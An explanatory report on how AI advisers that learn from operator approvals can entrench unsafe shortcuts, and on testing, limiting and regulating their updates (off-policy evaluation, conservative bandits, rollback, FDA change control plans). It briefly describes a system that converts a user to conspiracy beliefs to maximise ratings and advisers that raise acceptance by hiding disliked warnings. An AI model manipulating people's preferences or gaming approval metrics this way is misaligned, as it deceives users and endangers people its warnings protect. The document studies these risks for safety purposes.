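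People gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they were not simply copying it. Similarly, asking operators to decide before showing them the advice keeps that advice from influencing their decision, but habits formed over months of earlier advice can still influence it.

The network exaggerated the original bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3 per cent switched to "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias toward "sad", it classified every group as sad, because always guessing the more common answer is the best strategy when the answers are otherwise random. Careless responses in an approval log could have a similar effect. If operators accept a recommendation 53 per cent of the time regardless of the situation, a model that predicts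 the most likely response will predict acceptance every time.

In another experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots was going right. Working with an accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, so a good system can improve people's judgment. A program that overestimated the share made their own estimates drift upwards. People believed that the accurate program had influenced them more, but the measured influence of the two programs was the same. Operators may therefore be poor judges of how much an adviser has changed them. Experienced operators might resist such influence better than these volunteers, especially if they soon see the results of their decisions.

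### How a shortcut becomes a recommendation

Suppose a plant's cooling pumps shut themselves off ten times a month, usually because of a harmless sensor fault. The written procedure requires a half-hour inspection before each restart. Operators can choose "inspect first" or "restart now" from a menu. One uninspected restart in 200 causes a fire.

The adviser keeps a score for "restart now". It counts each choice of that option as an approval (1) and each choice of "inspect first" as a rejection (0), and updates the score with the data-centre program's rule and a learning rate, η, of 0.1. When the score reaches 0.5, the screen marks "restart now" as recommended. At first, operators take the shortcut 20 per cent of the time. Then the plant cuts staff, and the share rises by five points a month:

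| Month | Operators choosing "restart now" | Average score at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.37 |
| 7 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 55% | 0.52 |
| 9 | 60% | 0.57 |

In month 8, the adviser starts to recommend the shortcut. Restarting this way is no safer than it was in month 1, but the recommendation makes it look like official policy, and new operators may never learn that it was once an exception.

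Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue that designers should model both directions of influence, from users to the system and from the system to users. In this example, the score rule covers the first direction. For the second, suppose that each month the recommendation wins over a tenth of the operators who still inspect first:

new *h* = *h* + 0.1(1 − *h*)

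where *h* is the share who choose "restart now". Starting from 60 per cent, *h* reaches 79 per cent after six months and 89 per cent after a year. Hiring more staff might have reversed the habit in month 6, but after month 8 the extra staff would also have to go against the advice on the screen.

People at the plant may see no sign of danger during this time. In the first nine months, operators restart without an inspection about 36 times, and there is an 83 per cent chance that none of these restarts causes a fire. They do so about 94 more times over the next year, and the chance of no fire over the whole period is still slightly better than even.

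### How fast the score should follow

A lower learning rate would delay the bad recommendation, but it would also delay good ones. Suppose instead that the plant installs pumps that check themselves, so inspections become pointless and the share of operators choosing "restart now" jumps from 20 to 60 per cent at once. The table shows how long the average score takes to reach 0.5, and how much the score varied by chance before the jump.

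| Learning rate η | Restarts needed | Time | Standard deviation before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 12 days | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 6 weeks | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 138 | 14 months | 0.03 |

At the fastest rate, two shortcuts in a row can raise the score from 0.20 to 0.61, so one impatient operator may cause the adviser to recommend the shortcut. At the slowest rate, the adviser keeps recommending unnecessary half-hour inspections for more than a year after the new pumps arrive.

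No learning rate solves this problem, because the operators' choices could look the same whether the pumps have improved or a bad habit has spread. Slow updating is usually safer when a mistake could cause a fire, but only if someone uses the extra time to find out why the choices changed. Engineers can keep the rate low and still avoid much of the delay by resetting the score by hand when they know the equipment has changed.

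### Normalisation of deviance

People can drift towards danger without any software. In January 1986, rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch, explains "normalisation of deviance" in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*: people inside an organisation come to see behaviour as normal that outsiders would see as deviant.

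Engineers had known about damage to the O-rings for years. They added heat-resistant putty and made other repairs, and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After each sign of danger, staff reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. They compared the latest damage with what they had accepted last time, so the standard moved a little with each review. Vaughan found no calculated wrongdoing. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan calling the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

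The adviser's score has the same weakness, because the update rule compares each new response with the current score, which already depends on earlier responses. In the pump example, the score never rises by more than about 0.05 in a month, and no single increase looks alarming. Comparing it with the original score would show a rise of 0.37 by month 9.

In a more recent example, a Gulfstream jet crashed during takeoff at Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014, killing seven people. Its controls were still locked, and the pilots had skipped the check that would have revealed this. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the pilots had not done complete checks before 98 per cent of their previous 175 takeoffs. An adviser that learned from those flights would have been trained almost entirely on successful takeoffs without complete checks.

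### Whose standard should count

Written procedures can be out of date or too general, and operators often have good reasons to depart from them. In Topaz and colleagues' larger study, 50.9 per cent of the recorded reasons for overriding an allergy alert were that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study of what happened to patients after such overrides, and it reported that harm was infrequent. A system that always enforced the written procedure would keep interrupting doctors who were mostly right.

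Operators' practice deserves more weight when their experience is evidence about the danger in question. A patient's earlier doses are fairly direct evidence about the next dose. By contrast, 36 pump restarts without a fire provide very little evidence about a risk of one in 200. Even if the risk were one in 50, there would be about a 48 per cent chance of seeing no fires in 36 restarts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below one in 200, the plant would need about 600 uninspected restarts without a fire, which would take five years even if operators took the shortcut every time.

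The system may also have shaped the practice it learns from. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse software that can change what people want. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who rates the first exposure at −100 but becomes a believer and rates each later one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it will convert him, because the total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An adviser that quickly follows current approvals has a similar incentive if it plans far enough ahead. The simple pump adviser doesn't plan, but it can still reinforce a habit by accident.

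Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this result but can preserve bad preferences. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system first measures his preferences, the system will keep him believing in them. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob will ask for the same content again. Similarly, if engineers first trained the pump adviser in month 9, the shortcut would become its normal response.

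Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them: some encourage unwanted influence, while others are so restrictive that the system can do almost nothing. One of the restrictive objectives allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system under each of their possible preferences. A plant could adapt this idea by changing a recommendation only when both the current crew and outside engineers who work from the written procedure agree. The self-checking pumps would probably pass this test, but the shortcut would not. The main drawback is delay when one group is wrong.

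A plant also has an advantage over Bob's system, because whether a restart causes a fire doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Engineers can investigate the risk directly. People may still disagree about how much production to give up to reduce it. Operators shouldn't decide that alone, since a fire could also harm neighbours who never appear in the approval log.

### Telling the causes apart

Repeated reference cases can show whether operators have changed. Every few months, operators respond in a simulator to the same set of cases, some of which include bad recommendations. Since the cases stay the same, changes in the plant's equipment can't directly explain a change in the responses. If ten operators each judge eight bad recommendations each time, the 80 responses are enough to detect a rise in acceptance from 20 to 40 per cent about four times in five.

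Engineers should present some test cases without the system's advice. If operators still do well on these but accept more bad advice on the rest, they are probably relying too much on the system. If they also do worse without advice, they may have lost skill or absorbed the system's bias. Operators may remember repeated cases, so engineers need to vary details that don't affect the answer. Engineers also need to update the correct answers when the equipment changes.

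Change-point tests estimate when a trend began. Cha and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the override rate and searched for the month where a bend between them best matched the data. The date can rule out some causes, though it doesn't identify the actual one. In the pump example, the rise begins in month 2, six months before the adviser recommends the shortcut, so the recommendation can't have started it.

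Such a test works much better with the Seoul hospital's 150,000 alerts a month than with ten restarts. With only ten, a monthly rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of about 13 points, so a rise of five points a month could go unnoticed for some time. Engineers should also test different kinds of alert separately, because a growing share of repeated alerts could look like a change in operators' behaviour.

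Comparing sites can reveal a local habit. After the Bedford crash, NBAA, the US business aviation association, studied 143,756 flights from 2013 to 2015 for *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016). Crews did only a partial check before 15.62 per cent of flights and no valid check before 2.03 per cent, according to Aerossurance's *Business Aviation Compliance With Pre Take-off Flight Control Checks*. The Bedford crew did not complete the full check before 98 per cent of flights, far more than the study's combined rate of about 18 per cent. But 18 per cent is also too high for a required safety check, so an industry average is a poor substitute for a written standard.

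Comparing sites can also help separate the system's effect from other causes. If approval of the shortcut rises just as much at a similar plant without the adviser, the adviser is probably not the main cause. If it rises only where the adviser operates, and local changes in staffing and equipment don't explain the rise, engineers should suspect the adviser.

Operators can also improve for their own reasons. After investigators published their preliminary report on the crash, the share of flights with no valid check fell by about half, to 1.47 per cent. Flying magazine notes that the flight data are anonymous, so they don't show why crews skip the check. A plant manager can ask the operators directly, and an answer such as "there's nobody free to do the inspection" would explain the rise in shortcuts sooner than a statistical test would.

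## How an update can be tested and limited

Suppose engineers at the plant have retrained the adviser on a year of operators' responses. The new version fits the log better than the one in use, but the log leaves out many outcomes, and the operators' habits may have changed during the year. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) arranges the possible checks as a ladder, from estimates on old records through stress tests and trials in use to monitoring after release. Zhao mainly argues that a good score on old records is not evidence that a system will improve care. Checks higher on the ladder give better evidence, but they take longer and expose people to the new version, so engineers usually start with the log.

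### Estimating a candidate's value from the log

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. One method is the inverse-propensity weighting used earlier for single decisions. For a sequence of decisions, the weights are multiplied together. If the new policy always picks one action, and the old policy picked it half the time, a matching sequence of ten decisions has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Only about one logged sequence in 1,024 matches, so even a large log may contain very little evidence about the new policy.

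Engineers can instead train a model to predict how well the candidate would do from each situation. A common method, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the candidate fixed and learns the value of each action, assuming that the candidate makes every later decision. Its estimates vary less than weighted ones, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. "Doubly robust" methods combine weighting with a model. Zhao recommends reporting several estimates and treating agreement between them only as a diagnostic, because they can all share a false assumption. For example, if an operator stopped a pump because of a rattle that nobody recorded, none of these methods will account for the rattle.

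A learning system also estimates how good its own policy is, but this estimate is unreliable. Training picks the actions with the highest estimated values, so it favours actions whose values are overestimated. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found that such estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

### Whether offline estimates predict performance in use

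Rhee trained software on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to choose drugs that prevent blood clots. Weighting was useless because the effective sample size was only about 94 patients, or 0.21 per cent of the total. The software's choices appeared slightly better than the doctors' under fitted Q-evaluation. When the reward included a penalty for early deterioration, the result looked very convincing (p = 0.0002).

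But the reward depended mainly on how disabled patients were after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the estimated improvement fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. This adjustment can also remove some of a treatment's real effect, but Rhee estimates that share at about 27 per cent, too little to explain a fall of 75 per cent. A plant could make the same mistake if it rewarded an adviser for the reactor's temperature an hour after each alarm, because mild faults tend to end well whatever the adviser recommends.

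Rhee's study shows that a promising estimate can be fragile, but nobody tried the policy on patients. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, could compare predictions with performance because their patients were simulated. Their simulator models 30 people with type 1 diabetes, and American regulators accept it as a substitute for animal studies. A fairly competent controller set the patients' insulin at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three learning methods on the controller's records and tested the resulting policies on six patients they had set aside.

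They also trained the same methods on records averaged into two-hour or four-hour blocks, a common practice because most learning methods expect decisions at regular intervals. Every system trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the controller that had produced the data. Fitted Q-evaluation on the averaged records did not reveal this, and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the systems achieved. Its predictions were fairly accurate on the unprocessed records.

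Averaging can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. In real intensive-care records, averaging made insulin changes appear to come before the abnormal glucose readings that prompted them in more than 70 per cent of the cases examined. The evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so it repeated the error.

The good result for unprocessed records is probably a best case, because the simulated controller acted only on information in the records, while doctors and operators often use information that isn't recorded. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of this kind of learning in healthcare and found that 45 relied entirely on historical data and only three included a prospective trial on people. For now, offline evaluation is more useful for rejecting bad candidates than for deciding which ones to approve.

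### A rule for accepting an update

An estimate can be high by luck, so a careful rule also takes its uncertainty into account. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed the following:

accept the candidate if L ≥ V_old; otherwise keep the old policy

Here V_old is the value of the old policy, and *L* is a lower bound on the candidate's value. The method for calculating *L* must give a figure above the true value with a probability of at most δ, which the user chooses. When δ is 5 per cent and there are many cases, a simple version is

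L = average weighted outcome − 1.645 × s/√n

where *s* is the standard deviation of the weighted outcomes and *n* is the number of cases.

In the earlier example of 200 alarms, weighting gave an estimated success rate of 75 per cent for cutting the feed after every alarm. A few successes had a weight of ten, so *s* is about 2.13 and *L* is 0.50. If the present advice succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the rule rejects the candidate, even though it is probably better. With about 550 similar alarms, the rule would accept it.

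Engineers must test a candidate update on cases they did not use to choose it, because if they tried hundreds of candidates on the same cases, some would pass by luck. Thomas and colleagues used a fifth of their data to find one candidate and the rest to test it. In a simulated driving task, their strictest method accepted improvements with 900 recorded runs, while a method with looser statistical assumptions needed as few as 50. Both made mistakes less than 0.6 per cent of the time, below the permitted 5 per cent.

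The guarantee assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is false if the equipment or the operators change. It is also weak for rare actions, such as emergency shutdowns. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a related method that copies the old policy wherever the log has fewer than a set number of examples. With this method, the adviser would keep its old advice about emergency shutdowns, which is sensible if that advice was good.

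The biggest limitation is that a guarantee based on approvals covers only approval, not safety. In the data-centre example, engineers accepted 80 per cent of recommendations with the lower display threshold and 29 out of 30 with the higher one. The 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the acceptance rate for the higher threshold is about 85 per cent, so that threshold passes the test even though it hides seven warnings of serious faults. The same limitation applies to any check that counts approvals, even a trial in a real plant.

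### Why a bad update eventually passes

A candidate that is slightly worse than the old policy can have up to a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If engineers tested such a candidate every week, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass within a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93 per cent

The chance exceeds 50 per cent after 14 weeks. Real candidates are often improvements, which lowers the risk. If only one in ten is bad, the chance over a year is about 23 per cent, which is still high for a plant where one bad version could cause a fire.

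Thomas and colleagues' paper originally stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over *k* updates is at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this limit to *k*δ. With δ at 5 per cent, the limit reaches 100 per cent at the twentieth update and no longer guarantees anything.

Engineers can keep the risk for a whole year of weekly updates at 5 per cent by using a stricter test for each update. This would require a δ of about 0.1 per cent and roughly three and a half times as much data per test. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) makes a similar correction when it tests several candidates. The test cases also need to be new. If engineers reuse them, each result influences the next candidate, and the candidates gradually become fitted to the test.

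One bad update can also make another more likely. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) compares each candidate with the policy currently in use, so after a bad update, the next candidate only has to beat a worse policy. Requiring each candidate to beat the original policy as well would stop a slow decline like the one in NASA's O-ring reviews.

### How many clean cases it takes

Rare failures need far more data than average performance does. If each decision fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is approximately

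p = 3/n

The table applies this formula to a company whose plants together make 2,000 decisions a week.

| Cases without a failure | Time needed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 week | 1 in 670 |
| 8,000 | 4 weeks | 1 in 2,700 |
| 30,000 | 15 weeks | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | Almost 3 years | 1 in 100,000 |

To show that a version fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, the company would have to leave it unchanged for 15 weeks. With weekly updates, no version runs long enough to reach the second row. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, or 24 weeks. These figures assume that failures are visible immediately, so a crack that an inspector finds after eighteen months would count as a clean case in every row but the last.

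Evidence about the old version can still be used where the new version gives the same advice. Suppose an update changes the advice in 2 per cent of situations. For the changes to add less than one failure per 10,000 decisions, the failure rate among the changed cases must be below 1 in 200, and showing that takes 600 cases without a failure. Live use produces only 40 changed cases a week, so collecting 600 would take 15 weeks. But engineers can run both versions on last year's log, which would contain about 2,000 situations where the advice differs, and ask experts to review 600 of them immediately. The experts' verdicts are weaker evidence than real outcomes, but much better than one week of live use without a failure.

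### Capping the loss while the system learns

Some systems have to try new actions in use because the log contains too few examples. A conservative bandit limits how much this can cost compared with a known default. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that at every moment

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward from always using the default

If α is 0.05, the system's total reward may never fall more than 5 per cent below what the default action would have earned. The algorithm tracks a budget, which is the amount by which its total reward exceeds that minimum. In each round, it picks the action that looks most promising, with some credit for actions it has rarely tried. It then makes a cautious estimate of the budget after that action. If the estimate is zero or more, it takes the action. Otherwise, it uses the default.

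Suppose the default response to an alarm succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.8 on average. Each use adds 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to the budget. A new action might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The system therefore has to use the default 19 times before its first experiment. If the new action does well, its cautious estimate rises and the system can try it more often.

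This works well for limiting ordinary losses, such as wasted product, but poorly for preventing disasters, because the system can build up enough budget from small gains to allow one very large loss. An adviser that has built up $50 of budget on each of 20,000 alarms has $1 million, the cost of one tank explosion. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter condition, that the expected reward in every round must be at least 1 − α times the default's. This prevents the system from building up a budget, but a small chance of an explosion may still barely change the expected reward.

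### Rules that learning cannot change

For known dangers, designers can take the decision away from the learning system. Zhao argues that a hard medical exclusion, such as a drug that a patient must never receive, should not be just a large negative reward, because optimisation can accept the penalty in exchange for other rewards. In the cooling pump example, suppose skipping the inspection saves time worth 10 points and a fire loses 1,000. If one uninspected restart in 200 causes a fire, the expected loss is only 5 points, so training favours the shortcut. A large enough penalty would reverse this, but engineers would have to set it correctly and recheck it whenever another reward changed. A fixed rule that blocks the recommendation "restart now" works whatever the scores are. It would also have stopped the adviser from recommending the shortcut in month 8, when most operators were taking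 it.

Designers can also build limits into training. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the usual methods limit violations only on average. Separate safety filters can give strict guarantees, but someone has to know in advance what is safe, and the filters can intervene abruptly if the learning system keeps pushing against the limit. The researchers' method learns performance and safety together. In simulated tests it had almost no violations, a good result for a learned policy but weaker than a guarantee.

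A filter also depends on its instruments. At Milford Haven, where the control system showed a closed valve as open, a rule based on the valve's position would have failed. A filter that only blocks actions also can't restore a warning that the adviser has learned not to show, so a plant needs rules that force certain warnings onto the screen, such as a warning for any reactor temperature above a set limit. Rules can also become outdated. When the plant installs pumps that check themselves, an engineer has to review the inspection rule and remove it, and operators' approvals alone should not be enough to remove it.

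### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the new version receives live data and records its advice, but operators still see only the old version's advice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a run in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists couldn't see the software's output, so it didn't affect patients' care. The team reviewed the output afterwards and used it to choose settings and prepare the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

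Shadow running is good for finding practical problems that don't show up in old records. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, it tests whether data arrive reliably, whether more values are missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. At the plant, it would show if the candidate raised 60 alarms an hour instead of six, or needed a laboratory result that arrives the next morning.

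Hiding the candidate's warnings from everyone also avoids one distortion in the approval log. A hidden warning can't prevent the failure it predicts, so a correct warning doesn't end up looking like a false alarm. The old version's warnings still prevent some failures, however, which can make the candidate's correct warnings look false.

A shadow run can't measure how people respond. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it can't directly establish whether software reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. At the plant, operators might ignore the new advice, misunderstand it or trust it too much, and these problems would appear only once operators saw the advice.

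### Release to a few sites, and rollback

Releasing the candidate at a few plants shows how operators respond and limits how many people a fault can harm. Suppose the company's 2,000 weekly decisions come equally from ten plants, and two of them use the candidate for four weeks. The trial then covers 1,600 decisions, which gives the company an 80 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, but only a 15 per cent chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. The trial can catch common faults, but finding none is little evidence that rare ones are absent.

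If the two test plants are volunteers, they may have the keenest operators and the newest equipment. Choosing at random is fairer, but with only two plants it can still produce an unusual pair. Zhao warns that a policy that works in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing or record-keeping. Engineers should also decide beforehand which outcomes would stop the release, even if operators like the new version.

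If an update causes problems, the company can return to the previous version, as long as it has kept that version ready to run. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, which would be far too slow for a reactor that can overheat in minutes. Zhao recommends monitoring the system's actions, outcomes, overrides and data quality, and treating a material change as a reason for review, rollback or new tests.

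Rolling back an update restores the old software but not the plant's earlier state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that trying new policies can lead to situations from which even the old policy struggles to recover. If the new version has let a tank overfill, for example, the old version may have no good advice. Operators may also keep habits they learned from the faulty version. Operators' approvals of that version's advice remain in the log, so the next retraining could bring the fault back unless engineers mark or remove them.

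### When a more accurate version makes the team worse

An update can also do harm by introducing errors in cases the old version got right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95 per cent accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. A new version is 98 per cent accurate, but it makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and follows bad advice that the old version would not have given.

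The researchers tested this effect in an online game. Workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a program that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead have the answer computed, which earned nothing but carried no risk. The program made mistakes in a consistent pattern, such as on every blue square, so workers could learn when to distrust it. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the program's accuracy to 85 per cent. Workers scored lower than they would have with no update if it introduced new kinds of mistakes, and higher if it only removed old ones.

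The size of the penalty explains why. A worker who knows exactly when the program is wrong accepts the other 80 per cent of its advice and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose that after the update, all of the program's mistakes, 15 per cent of cases, are among the objects the worker used to trust. The worker still avoids the old 20 per cent, so the average falls to

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

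Once the worker learns the new pattern, the average rises to 3.4 cents, slightly more than before the update. Operators may never reach that point if their company updates the system every week. Learning the pattern would also take longer in a plant than in the game, because mistakes are rarer there.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained simple models to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was better overall, but the compatibility score was 0.40. A neural network on the same task scored 0.76. Most updates add much less new data, so they may change the model less.

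Training can reduce new mistakes by penalising them more heavily:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. In the researchers' tests, some extra compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, but high compatibility reduced it more. An engineer shouldn't reject a much safer version just because operators need to get used to it. It may be better to train them on its new mistakes before release.

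Newer language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small, openly available models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and each updated version failed on 17 to 40 of the problems its predecessor had solved. No warning sign they tested, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's output, worked best across all tasks and updates. Some signs were still useful enough for sending risky cases back to the old model, though Sheng and Lu tested this only as a proof of concept.

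People often misjudge whether an update has helped, even when it uses their own corrections. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simple agent that collected balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The software then chose the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections. In a group that received every update automatically, 74 per cent of the updates improved the agent's score on the board the person had corrected, but only 65 per cent improved it across 18 different boards.

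Other participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. They made the right choice for only 42 per cent of harmful updates when they saw both versions on the board they had corrected, and for 73 per cent when they saw the board where the two versions' scores differed most. The researchers found that board using the true score, which engineers at a plant don't have. But engineers can find situations where the old and new advice differ and a mistake would be serious, and show those to operators before the release.

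## What regulators allow to change after approval

After an update passes its tests, its maker may still need a regulator's permission to release it. Suppose the adviser has learned from a year of corrections to recommend opening the cooling valve further on hot days. The regulator could keep the system locked, so that operators get the new advice only after a fresh review. It could agree in advance on limits and required tests, such as opening the valve no more than ten percentage points further, and let the maker release any update that meets them. Or it could approve a system that keeps learning in use, so the advice could change the same afternoon an operator corrects it.

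American rules for medical devices have moved towards allowing changes that a company has planned in advance. The EU's AI Act also allows such changes, including those that a system learns in use. Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on systems that stop learning before approval. Nuclear regulators judge a change by its possible effect on safety.

### How the FDA came to approve changes in advance

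The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and some software counts as a device. A maker normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A review usually takes several months, so this rule works for a device that changes every few years but not for a program that engineers retrain every month.

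In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use machine learning. The devices it had authorised until then were typically locked, meaning their algorithms didn't change with use. The paper proposed that makers describe in their first application both the changes they expected to make and how they would make those changes safely. One hypothetical example was an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. If the maker had planned to reduce false alarms without missing more real ones, and a retrained version achieved this in the agreed tests, the maker could release it without another review. If the maker also wanted to claim that the monitor could predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it would have to return to the FDA, because the plan didn't include that claim.

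About 130 stakeholders responded, and many wanted the FDA to regulate lightly, according to Citeline's *A Brave New World*. The FDA followed with an action plan in 2021. The first change plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That authorisation came in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, more than five years after the discussion paper. The final guidance closely followed the earlier draft, except that it covered AI in general instead of only machine learning, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025). The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

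### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan states which changes a maker may later make and how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts, shown here with an invented example of software that warns doctors about drug doses for patients with weak kidneys:

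| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What may change | The risk level that triggers a warning for adults, up to four times a year |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release each change | Retrain on records from at least five hospitals, test on other patients, and release only if the software catches 95 per cent of dangerous doses |
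| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will control the risks | Fewer warnings could mean more overdoses among elderly patients, so test that group separately |

The planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, according to a legal alert by Ballard Spahr (2025). A maker could plan to improve accuracy, accept data from new equipment or improve performance for a particular group of patients. If a change is outside the plan or fails the plan's tests, the maker must make a new submission before releasing it.

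The choice of test matters most for a system that learns from approvals. A plan to "raise the acceptance rate by five points" is specific, limited and verifiable, but the software could meet that target by hiding warnings that doctors dislike. A reviewer should therefore insist on a measure of correct doses or patient outcomes.

A plan can cover automatic updates and updates for a single site. According to Ballard Spahr, the maker must state whether changes are automatic or manual, whether they apply everywhere or locally, and how often they may occur. A plan could therefore allow a hospital's copy of the software to adjust itself every month, but as of November 2024 the FDA had not approved any device that learns continuously, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate.

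Local updates are also hard to test. If 200 hospitals each update their copy every month, the maker has 2,400 versions a year to check. A small hospital might have only 20 dangerous doses in its test records. If the test requires a version to catch 95 per cent of them, or 19 of the 20, a version that catches only 90 per cent of dangerous doses on average still has a 39 per cent chance of passing. A maker could avoid the small samples by testing every local version on a large shared set of patients, but that would not show whether the version suits the hospital's own patients.

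An early device with a change control plan is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It helps a nurse or other user position an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA's 2021 action plan praised the maker for using a change control plan to cover future modifications. This kind of software suits such a plan because experts can judge from the pictures whether a new version is better. A plan is harder to write for advisory software whose mistakes may take months to appear. More than four years after the authorisation, the FDA had still approved no device that learns continuously from its users, so Caption Guidance was not one either.

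### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. These devices are harder to test than earlier software because users can ask them almost anything and their answers vary. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, disagrees in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), citing a device from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes the device as a conversation built around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about whether a language model that doesn't make the medical decision counts.

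The FDA's paper identifies three ways a device can change after release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The maker may update or retrain the device, its model may keep changing during use, or another company may update the general-purpose model on which the device depends. Periodic retraining on a log of operator approvals belongs to the first category, and online adaptation to the second.

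In the third case, the device's advice can change even though neither its maker nor its users have done anything. Innolitics has proposed running a standard test every night to catch such changes. This would reveal a sudden fault by the next morning, but only if the test included the kind of case the fault affects.

The FDA is considering controls under which the maker might only have to keep internal records of some changes but would need the FDA's permission before making others. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains how the maker could rerun the tests from the original review after a change and compare the results. A change control plan could cover some changes, such as adjusting a warning level between 20 and 40 per cent. Generative AI makes such plans difficult because the maker can't list every answer that a reworded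 instruction to a language model might alter.

### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the standard tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance. Other AI systems might do some of the monitoring, although someone would need to evaluate those systems too.

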